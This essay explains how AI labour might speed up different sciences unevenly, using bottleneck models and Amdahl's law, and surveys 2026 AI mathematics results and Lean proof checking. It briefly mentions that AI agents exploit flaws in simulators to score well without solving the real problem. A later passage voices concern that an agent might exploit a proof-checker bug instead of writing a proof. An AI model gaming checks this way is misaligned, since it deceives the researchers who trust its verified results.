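# Which scientific fields AI labour would speed up first, and the risks that follow

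## What does it mean for AI labour to speed up a field?

AI systems now do part of the work of scientific research, and some sciences can use that work far more than others. Mathematics is near the top of that range and medicine near the bottom. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, often in minutes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that some ten thousand of its AI agents had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that formalising and checking the 166-page argument took 17 hours. A drug can't be checked this way, because doctors have to give it to patients and wait. After an AI system finds a promising molecule, staged clinical testing can last a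 decade, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026).

*AI labour is* research work done by AI systems that would otherwise need skilled people, such as reading the literature, writing code or designing experiments. A field's *speed-up* is the factor by which its rate of progress rises, so a field with a speed-up of three makes three years' progress in one. A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the pace of the whole however fast the other steps become. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines a case from materials science in which agents propose ten thousand compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment. Simulations cut these to forty, the programme picks six for synthesis, and only two fit the instrument's schedule. The instrument is the bottleneck, because it would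 still have room for only two if the agents proposed a hundred thousand compositions.

Buying a second instrument would ease that bottleneck, but money cannot shorten *serial time*, the calendar time that must pass in sequence, such as the weeks cells take to grow or the years doctors spend following patients. *Verification* means checking that a result is correct, whether by formal proof, running code, experiment or trial. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Research is *dual use* when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

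### Saved time and extra papers are not yet progress

Most evidence that AI speeds up science concerns the time scientists save on single tasks. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and using most of that time for more research. But extra hours for scientists do not necessarily speed up their field. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives further figures from the same survey. Of the scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output. About 44% of all respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. These figures are self-reported, and recruitment through online panels may have favoured heavy users of AI.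 Still, a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI helped scientists produce hypotheses faster but not test them faster.

Paper counts are also a misleading measure of progress. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 41.3 million papers that predates today's research agents, found that scientists who use AI in their research publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the comparison does not show that AI tripled anyone's output. The analysis also found that science as a whole was narrowing its focus, because AI-assisted work concentrates in the areas with the most data. If the additional papers cover a narrower range of topics, they could add little or no progress.

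Progress is hard to measure because it depends on which results turn out to be right and to matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments than before, but warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match those figures. DeBardeleben goes further, arguing that a laboratory could use millions of agent-hours and get almost nowhere if its experiments and reviewers cannot keep up with the output. Yet 98% of the scientists surveyed by Liao, Shan and Chatterji in *Science at the Frontier* (2026) expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. That reasoning is doubtful because, as Liao and colleagues caution, gains on some tasks may do little for a science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. The economist Benjamin Jones has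 turned this point into a formal model.

### What more intelligence can buy

How much, then, does a field gain from more thinking if everything else stays as it was? Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, put the question in October 2024 in the language of economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed to ask in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He imagined millions of copies of an AI system, each abler than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed, and listed what would still hold them up:

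- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. A large project may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can cut.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies in orbit around one another, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
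- Constraints from humans. These include the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation and misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

Only the last of these is absolute. Amodei expects the other limits to constrain AI at first, but he expects AI to find ways round them later, for instance by inventing a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. A field that abundant AI labour doesn't speed up in the first year may therefore still speed up within a decade.

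He also suggests how to tell where the returns are high. One sign is that the same few people make important discoveries again and again, which suggests they succeed through skill rather than luck or long searches. Another is that a discovery could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Amodei concludes from such cases that more talented researchers could raise the rate of biology's major discoveries tenfold or more, and he bases his optimistic forecast for medicine on that conclusion. The evidence is weak because it consists of famous successes chosen in hindsight, which show little about how many equally clever ideas failed in the lab.

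### A general acceleration would be uneven

If additional intelligence produces more progress in some fields than in others, a large increase in AI labour will speed up the sciences unevenly. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expected mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, because these fields advance through reasoning and simulation, and particle physics and drug development to speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

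According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set the pace. Medicine could stand still while mathematics and computing together produced a century's worth of progress. But a technology that needs both fast and slow fields can still be delayed by the slow ones. For example, a new treatment designed quickly with computational biology still has to go through slow trials.

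MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slow fields to gain more than one might think, because AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put enormous effort into designing the remaining experiments. Tomašev and colleagues accept old data and simulations as ways to filter out bad ideas, but not as substitutes for experiments. Records of past patients show correlations, which cannot reliably predict what a new treatment would do. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem. Better filters make each experiment more valuable, so a slow field does gain, but it still has to run the experiments.

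### Five properties for comparing fields

Amodei's list covers the limits on intelligence in general, and not every item on it helps to tell fields apart. Physical laws, where they bind, mostly limit how fast experiments can run. Intrinsic complexity creates a need for more experiments and cleaner data, and Amodei treats complexity, experiments and data as related in biology. That leaves physical experiments and data to compare, along with regulation, because it is the human constraint that differs most between fields. A rule alone can add serial time that faster analysis cannot shorten. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason was the agency's duty to give at least 15 days' public notice.

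Tacit skill needs to be added to Amodei's list as a fourth property. DeBardeleben points out that experimenters judge as they work whether the instrument is behaving normally, whether a specimen is representative, and whether an odd reading deserves a second look. They learn to do this from failed runs and imperfect data. An AI system that has read every published protocol still lacks the judgement that protocols leave out.

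Ease of verification has to be the fifth property. By the first four alone, theoretical work that needs no laboratory, new data, licence or manual skill should run at machine speed, but Gusev and Bernal Neira found that human review held it up. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic, the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that a full review would take them months.

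Easy verification helps developers train capable AI systems, and then helps scientists use what those systems produce. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (November 2025), Duraisamy argued that AI takes over tasks where success is clear and easy to measure, as in chess or Go. In his own field, turbulence, even the goal is sometimes unclear. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) observes that in most uses of machine learning, making a prediction takes more resources than checking it, so a better model is directly a better product. In much of science, however, checking the prediction takes more resources than making it.

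| Property | What to ask of a field | Little obstacle in | Large obstacle in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical experiments | How much work happens outside a computer, and how much serial time does it take? | Pure mathematics | Drug development |
| Data | Do the data exist, or must someone collect them? | Protein structure prediction | Particle physics |
| Regulation | Whose permission does a result need before people can test or use it? | Theoretical computer science | Medicine, commercial aviation |
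| Tacit skill | How much depends on skill that nobody has written down? | Software | Animal experiments |
| Ease of verification | How quickly and cheaply can someone establish that a result is correct? | Formal mathematics | Turbulence research |

DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable AI will also do the checking, since checking is a form of reasoning, and answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. This answer is convincing for laboratory science and weaker for theory, where machines can already check a good deal. Even in theory, someone has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original claim, because a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) locates the sensitive decisions in this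 translation from the original claim to the formal statement.

This also makes the most alarming estimates hard to accept. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) defines a "verification gap" between what science produces and what people can check, and suggests that the gap could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. The calculation uses the length of the tasks agents can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months, as a proxy for how much science they produce, and it assumes that human checking capacity never grows. Both assumptions are questionable. The gap existed before AI agents, though. In 2015, only 36% of a set of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results.

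### What research agents can do in late 2026

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a literature search. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, and more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents can do much less away from the computer. In a sixth area of Gusev and Bernal Neira's trial, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, but nobody has run them yet. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories,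 told Hall that automation in real laboratories covers a limited range of work, mostly some chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

### Why the order matters for safety

Much of this research is dual use, and the dangerous application and the protection against it often belong to different fields. An attack that consists only of code can arrive as soon as software research speeds up, while a vaccine still has to go through manufacture and trials, however early an AI system designs it. Slow steps can also protect people, since laboratory work delays any weapon that takes laboratory skill to make. Whether an acceleration is dangerous therefore depends on whether the threat or the protection arrives first, and work on protections that take years has to start early. Governments will also have less time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that speeding up technology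 amounts to slowing down whatever does not speed up with it, above all human judgement. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a pace at which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

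## How can a field's speed-up be calculated?

The obstacles in a field suggest whether AI labour would speed it up a lot or a little. Calculating the speed-up requires a rule for combining the tasks that AI improves with the tasks that stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, September 2025) proposes such a rule. Jones, who teaches at Northwestern University, uses a small model to answer Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence. The model gives the rate of progress that a fixed research budget produces on any chosen measure, such as the efficiency of solar cells or survival from a particular cancer.

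### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for instance, researchers have to identify the mutation that drives the tumour, work out the structure of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. People do some of these tasks and machines do others. "Machines" here covers microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Three quantities determine how fast the field moves:

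- The *automation share* is the fraction of a field's research tasks that machines can do. A task counts only if a machine gives more output per dollar on it than a researcher would.
- Machine productivity is how much the machines produce at the tasks they do, averaged over those tasks.
- Theta (θ) measures how strongly the tasks hold each other back.

The laboratory divides its budget among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress, and it moves money around when the machines improve.

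Theta sets the kind of average that turns the output of the separate tasks into progress. One raises each task's output to the power θ, takes the ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/θ. If θ is 1, this is the everyday arithmetic mean, and brilliance at one task makes up for failure at another. If θ is −1, the first step turns every output into its reciprocal and the last step turns the average back again. For two equally important tasks with outputs *a* and *b*, that gives

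2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

which is the harmonic mean. It is also the formula for average speed over two equal distances. A walker who climbs a hill at two kilometres an hour and comes down the same path in no time at all has still averaged only four, because the climb took as long as it did.

The table shows what happens when one of two tasks stays at an output of 1 while the other improves enormously.

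| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Average of 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | Infinite |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 | Infinite |
| −1/2 | Between geometric and harmonic | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller number | 1 | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero, which means that no amount of progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Jones (2026) summarised this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

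### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones takes his value for theta mainly from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, which he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated how team members' contributions combine in the team's output in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Theta was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. This means that a team in a typical field performs close to the harmonic mean of its members, so weaker members count for more than stronger ones.

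The team data are evidence of bottlenecks, but they only compare human researchers, who differ from each other far less than a human differs from a machine that does the same task a million times faster. Jones has to assume that the theta he measured over the narrow range also holds over the much wider one, and the data can't show whether it does.

Jones therefore also looks at what happened when machines became vastly better than people at important research tasks. Statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, which would take a lifetime by hand. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by similarly large factors. If θ were near 1, progress in economics, astronomy and biology should have accelerated dramatically. Jones sees no such acceleration and concludes that θ is low, probably near the value that corresponds to the harmonic mean.

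The historical argument is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. Jones concedes that it's hard to say how to measure the rate of progress in economics. Research may also have become harder while the tools improved. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, cite work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found research productivity falling in one domain after another. If that's right, the software may have prevented a slowdown, and so helped more than the lack of an obvious acceleration suggests.

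### What infinitely good machines would achieve

In American and OECD statistics, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Jones therefore takes the remaining third as the machines' share, while noting that part of it pays for buildings and materials. If θ is −1 and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, how much faster does the field go?

At θ = −1, tasks that take up a third of the budget also account for a third of what slows progress. If machines become infinitely productive at those tasks, that third disappears and progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(2/3), or 1.5. The machines then need almost no money, so the laboratory can spend their third of the budget on the tasks that people do. Spending on those tasks rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, which adds another factor of 1.5. Multiplying the two gives 2.25, the most a field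 could gain, on these assumptions, from perfect machines that take over no new tasks.

AI would not improve every machine; better software does not make a particle accelerator cheaper to build, for example. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, a sixth of the budget becomes free instead of a third, and the speed-up falls to 1/(5/6)², or 1.44.

The numbers get much larger when AI also takes over tasks from people. Let *h* be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do, and *k* the machines' original share of spending. With infinitely good machines and θ at −1,

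speed-up = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *k*))²

If AI automates 25% of the human tasks, *h* is 0.75 and the speed-up is 4. If it automates 90%, *h* is 0.1 and the speed-up is 225. Because *h* is squared, halving the human share quadruples the speed-up, so most of the gain comes when only a few human tasks are left.

The speed-up of 225 is an upper limit that fields would approach slowly. Jones also gives a general formula for machines that are very productive but not infinitely so, and his examples assume that machines already do half of all tasks. If 90% of the human tasks were automated, the formula gives a speed-up of about 14 with machines ten times as productive as now, and about 59 with machines a hundred times as productive. Automation adds surprisingly little if the machines don't improve. If machines took over every human task at their present average productivity, the field would again go only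 2.25 times as fast.

Jones calls AI transformative if it raises the rate of progress tenfold. At θ = −1, AI must take over at least 53% of the human tasks to reach that rate, and at 53% the machines would have to be infinitely productive. Automating half the tasks gives at most a ninefold gain. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, the machines need to be only about a hundred times as productive as now, and at 80% about ten times. This is Jones's reply to Amodei's millions of tireless geniuses. If they can do less than half of the work that human researchers do now, making them cleverer will not produce a tenfold acceleration.

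This all applies to the median field. Bottlenecks will be stronger in some fields and weaker in others, and Jones's formula shows how much the speed-up depends on their strength. In every case in the table, machines are infinitely good and account for a third of spending at the start.

| θ | No new tasks automated | The same, but AI does only half of the machine tasks | 25% of human tasks automated | 90% of human tasks automated | Human tasks to automate for a tenfold gain |
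|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 8 | 3,375 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 4 | 225 | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 58 | 68% |
| Minus infinity | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 15 | 85% |

For a field in which AI takes over few tasks, the uncertainty about theta hardly matters, because every plausible value gives a speed-up between about 1.2 and 3.4. For a field that AI automates almost completely, the speed-up ranges from 15 to several thousand. The model is therefore fairly reliable for identifying which fields would stay slow, but not for estimating how much the fast ones would speed up.

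### From research budgets to calendar time

Jones calculates progress per dollar. To know when a result will arrive, one needs calendar time, and for that there is an older and simpler formula. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole program when engineers speed up only part of it. It is a harmonic mean too, as Jones points out. To apply it to research, let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, which here includes reading, planning, coding, analysis and writing, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking. Then

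speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This example assumes that three projects each last 100 weeks today and that AI makes thinking 100 times faster. Each project's share of thinking time is illustrative, not measured in any field.

| Share of time spent thinking (illustrative) | Weeks left when thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up | Speed-up if thinking were only 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
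| 95% | 5.95 | 16.8 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 60.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 90.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A hundredfold acceleration of thinking is an ambitious assumption. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives roughly that figure for mainly cognitive tasks, based on reports including one of literature synthesis at 100 times the usual speed. In the two slower projects, however, a factor of 10 would give almost the same overall speed-up as a factor of 100, and even instant thinking would leave the speed-ups at 1.7 and 1.1.

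The speed-up depends mainly on the share of the work that AI can accelerate, and people who use the same formula disagree widely about that share. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, so doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. Duraisamy guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck in commercial aviation, where new technology also means retraining pilots and replacing fleets. That caps the speed-up at about 1.4 times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides the work differently and reaches a ceiling of about 10 times. It counts running assays and screening compounds as routine work that AI agents can speed up, and treats the remaining 10% as a chain of insights, each dependent on the one before.

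*The Novelty Bottleneck* presents its ceiling as consistent with Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. This agreement is little support for either, since the 90% and 10% are assumptions too. The argument about insight is also weaker than it seems, because although adding more agents can't shorten a chain of ideas that have to come in order, faster agents, such as those Amodei imagines, can. Serial experiments are harder to speed up, because faster thinking does not shorten them.

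Amdahl's law has no counterpart to Jones's second step, in which the laboratory spends the money it has saved on the remaining tasks. Where money can speed up those tasks, it is reasonable for Jones to square the speed-up. Where they consist of serial time, only the first step applies, so the 2.25 falls to 1.5, the 4 to 2, and the 225 to 15. A tenfold gain would then require AI to automate 85% of the human tasks instead of about half. Jones leaves serial time out of his model, so his figures are too high for any field that consists largely of waiting.

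Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many projects a field can run at once. If AI labour let a field run three times as many projects, and there were enough laboratories for them, the field might produce results at three times the rate even if no single project finished much sooner. This helps when the projects are independent, such as searches for different materials, but not when each project needs the result of the one before.

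### AI could change the list of tasks

Both calculations estimate how much faster AI would get through research as it is done now. The most serious objection is that AI might change how research is done. A field may run ten experiments because its theories are too weak to predict which one is worth running. If AI made better predictions, the field would need fewer experiments, and the thinking between them would also be faster.

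Amdahl's law can show how much this would matter. The project described earlier spends 10 weeks on thinking and 90 weeks on everything else. Instant thinking would shorten it from 100 weeks to 90, a speed-up of 1.1. Halving everything else, with the thinking still at human speed, would shorten it to 55 weeks, a speed-up of 1.8. If AI eliminated nine tenths of the other work and also made the thinking 100 times faster, the project would take just over nine weeks, a speed-up of 11. A field that seems slow could therefore rank much higher if AI turned out to be good at making experiments unnecessary.

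AI can also reduce the number of experiments researchers need by helping them choose better ones. If one candidate in ten works, researchers test ten on average to find a success. If AI raises the rate to one in two, they test only two. This saves calendar time only if it cuts the number of successive rounds of testing or shortens a round. If all ten tests would have run side by side, the laboratory saves money and materials but still has to wait for one full test.

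Agrawal, McHale and Oettl build a model that suits this kind of improvement better than Jones's. They divide discovery into four stages: generating a question, generating an idea, designing candidates and testing them. Scientific productivity is the product of productivity at the four stages. Doubling productivity at any one stage therefore doubles the total, so weak stages do far less harm than in a harmonic mean. If AI doubles the share of candidates that pass the test, the same number of tests produces twice as many successes. The gains are still limited, because several of the quantities behind the model are probabilities, which can't rise above 100%. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time.

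The two models seem to measure different kinds of improvement. A harmonic mean fits when AI does a stage faster, because the other stages still take the same time, while a product fits when AI does a stage better and so makes the next one more fruitful. Real research tools do some of both, which is another reason to doubt that a single theta can describe a field.

Machines may take over the experimental tasks too. A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, now works through its cycles at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* People still have to verify and interpret what it finds, so in Amdahl's terms only part of the slow 1 − *p* has become fast.

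New tools can also add tasks. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people continued to do a large share of the important tasks. If AI produces more hypotheses and people have to check them, it adds to the tasks that people do.

Jones treats the automation share as a fixed input, though it would rise as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this rise in a model of AI research, where a better AI system does its existing tasks more efficiently and can also do some that only people could do before. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), another recent model allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. These models do not refute Jones, whose formula gives a speed-up that rises steeply as the human share shrinks.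 The remaining disagreement is over how quickly that share shrinks, and whether it stops shrinking at tasks that no software can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that computing power for experiments may become such a limit even in AI research.

A speed-up may also change over time. Jones holds the research budget fixed, but in his model progress at first rises in proportion to spending. If AI made research so rewarding that funders doubled the budget, a speed-up of 1.44 would become 2.88. But discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out, which would slow progress. Jones cites evidence of this for computer chips and for the whole economy, and expects a burst of AI progress to have a larger effect at first than later.

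### The double bottleneck

A field's speed-up still differs from the speed-up of the things people want from science. Solar cells, drugs and spacecraft each have their own research process with its own bottlenecks, and the economy then combines the results. Jones argues that this combination lowers the average speed-up a second time, and calls this the "double bottleneck". Similarly, a cure for heart disease lengthens life less than one might hope if cancer and dementia remain.

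Suppose that research makes nine of ten equally important industries 100 times as productive and leaves the tenth unchanged. The arithmetic mean of productivity rises about 90-fold, but the harmonic mean rises only about ninefold. If five of the ten are unchanged, the harmonic mean does not quite double. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who hold that the slowest field does not determine the overall rate of progress, are in effect using something closer to the arithmetic mean. That is defensible for counting discoveries, but Jones has the better case on living standards. He pointed out in his talk that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10<sup>17</sup> over five decades, while productivity in the whole economy has roughly tripled.

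The second averaging can also make change slow to appear. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl report a growth model by Chad Jones (a different economist) and Christopher Tonetti. In this model, automation eventually accelerates growth, but output is only 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% after 40.

Even small speed-ups compound over time. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth by his factor of 1.44, from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

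### What one would have to measure

To apply the model to a real field, one must first define what counts as progress. AlphaFold does nearly all the work of predicting protein shapes, but only one of the many tasks involved in developing a new cancer drug. The narrower the goal, the larger the speed-up one can report, so estimates for two fields are comparable only if their goals are about equally broad.

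The next step is to list the tasks and find out which of them AI does reliably and more cheaply than people. Jones's example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its developers divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time scored 21%. That score is now out of date, but the method would still work and could be repeated in chemistry or economics. The costs should include checking, because an analysis that an AI system writes for a dollar is still expensive if a scientist needs a day to find the mistake in it.

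An ordinary benchmark score is the wrong summary for calculating a field's speed-up, because it is an arithmetic mean. Scoring 98% on an exam is very good, but a rocket with 98% of its parts working may not fly. Where one error ruins the result, the 2% a system gets wrong can matter more than everything it gets right, and the average used has to reflect that.

Theta is harder to measure. Jones proposes experiments that vary the effort or skill put into individual tasks and measure the effect on the final result. Experiments with AI systems would also avoid the long extrapolation from human teams, at least for the tasks tested.

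Calculating a speed-up in calendar time requires a record of how research time is spent, which Jones's three quantities do not include. The record would have to separate serial time from the waits that money can shorten, and count the successive rounds of experiment before a typical result. It would also have to continue for years, since AI may change the number of rounds. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl likewise call for data that follow scientific workflows over time, so that researchers can see where AI helps in each field and how that changes.

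## Why did mathematics and theoretical computer science speed up first?

By Amdahl's law, AI labour speeds up a field most when thinking takes up nearly all the research time. Mathematics comes closest to this, along with theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems about what computers can calculate and how fast. Nobody in these fields has to wait for cells to grow, recruit patients or ask a regulator for permission to test an idea.

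The written record in these fields is also unusually complete. A published proof is the argument itself, whereas a biology paper describes an experiment and leaves out much of the skill that made it work. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, says a key ingredient of AI's success is that the models have taken in all past work in mathematics, which no human mathematician can do.

Philosophy has most of these advantages too, yet AI has not settled a comparable list of philosophical questions. A likely reason is that nobody can check a philosophical answer the way a computer can check a proof. Automatic checking also gives developers a training signal. A model attempts a problem many times, a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that passed. Developers can repeat this millions of times because no person has to mark the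 work. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Proof checkers only partly explain why these fields sped up first. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and only about 45% came with code for Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). The models had evidently become good at ordinary written proofs as well. AI companies have also treated famous problems as a benchmark, so part of the lead may come from their effort rather than from the nature of the field.

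### What a proof checker establishes

In Lean, mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs as computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Mathlib, the main library of such results, contains nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

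Translating proofs into code used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The theorem was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof checkers (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

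A valid proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement. Buzzard gives the example on Xena of the statement that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> does not equal *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it could pass.

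Readers also have to check that the code covers the result they care about. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

Sometimes the statement is too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had formalised the classification in 24 days and exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. The statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code. Buzzard had yet to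 meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the list omitted a group, the statement would be false and no proof of it could pass. But this reasoning works only for errors that make the statement false, so an error that made it easier to prove could go unnoticed.

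The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a thorough check looks like. The hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859, bears on how evenly the prime numbers spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

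- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof, so a bug in Lean's kernel could not have let it through alone.

A Lean file can declare new axioms, so its author could assume what the file is supposed to prove. It is therefore also important to check which axioms a proof uses. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

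The extra checkers were a response to several bugs that AI models found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when the models became very good at finding bugs (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, one of them written by Breitner, have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. After all these checks, the chance that the Riemann proof is wrong is tiny, but nobody has learned from them why the hypothesis is true.

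### The results of 2026

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no other system had solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a test that Epoch has since built from 68 questions that were still open in August 2026. The questions are written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so Epoch can mark the answers without knowing them in advance.

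AI had begun to solve open problems by then. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, August 2026) discusses ten major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI had just announced. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them in his lifetime. It concerns a group of points in which every two are joined by a line in one of *k* colours. If the group is large enough, some three points must form a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, six points are enough. The new proof shows that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with *k*.

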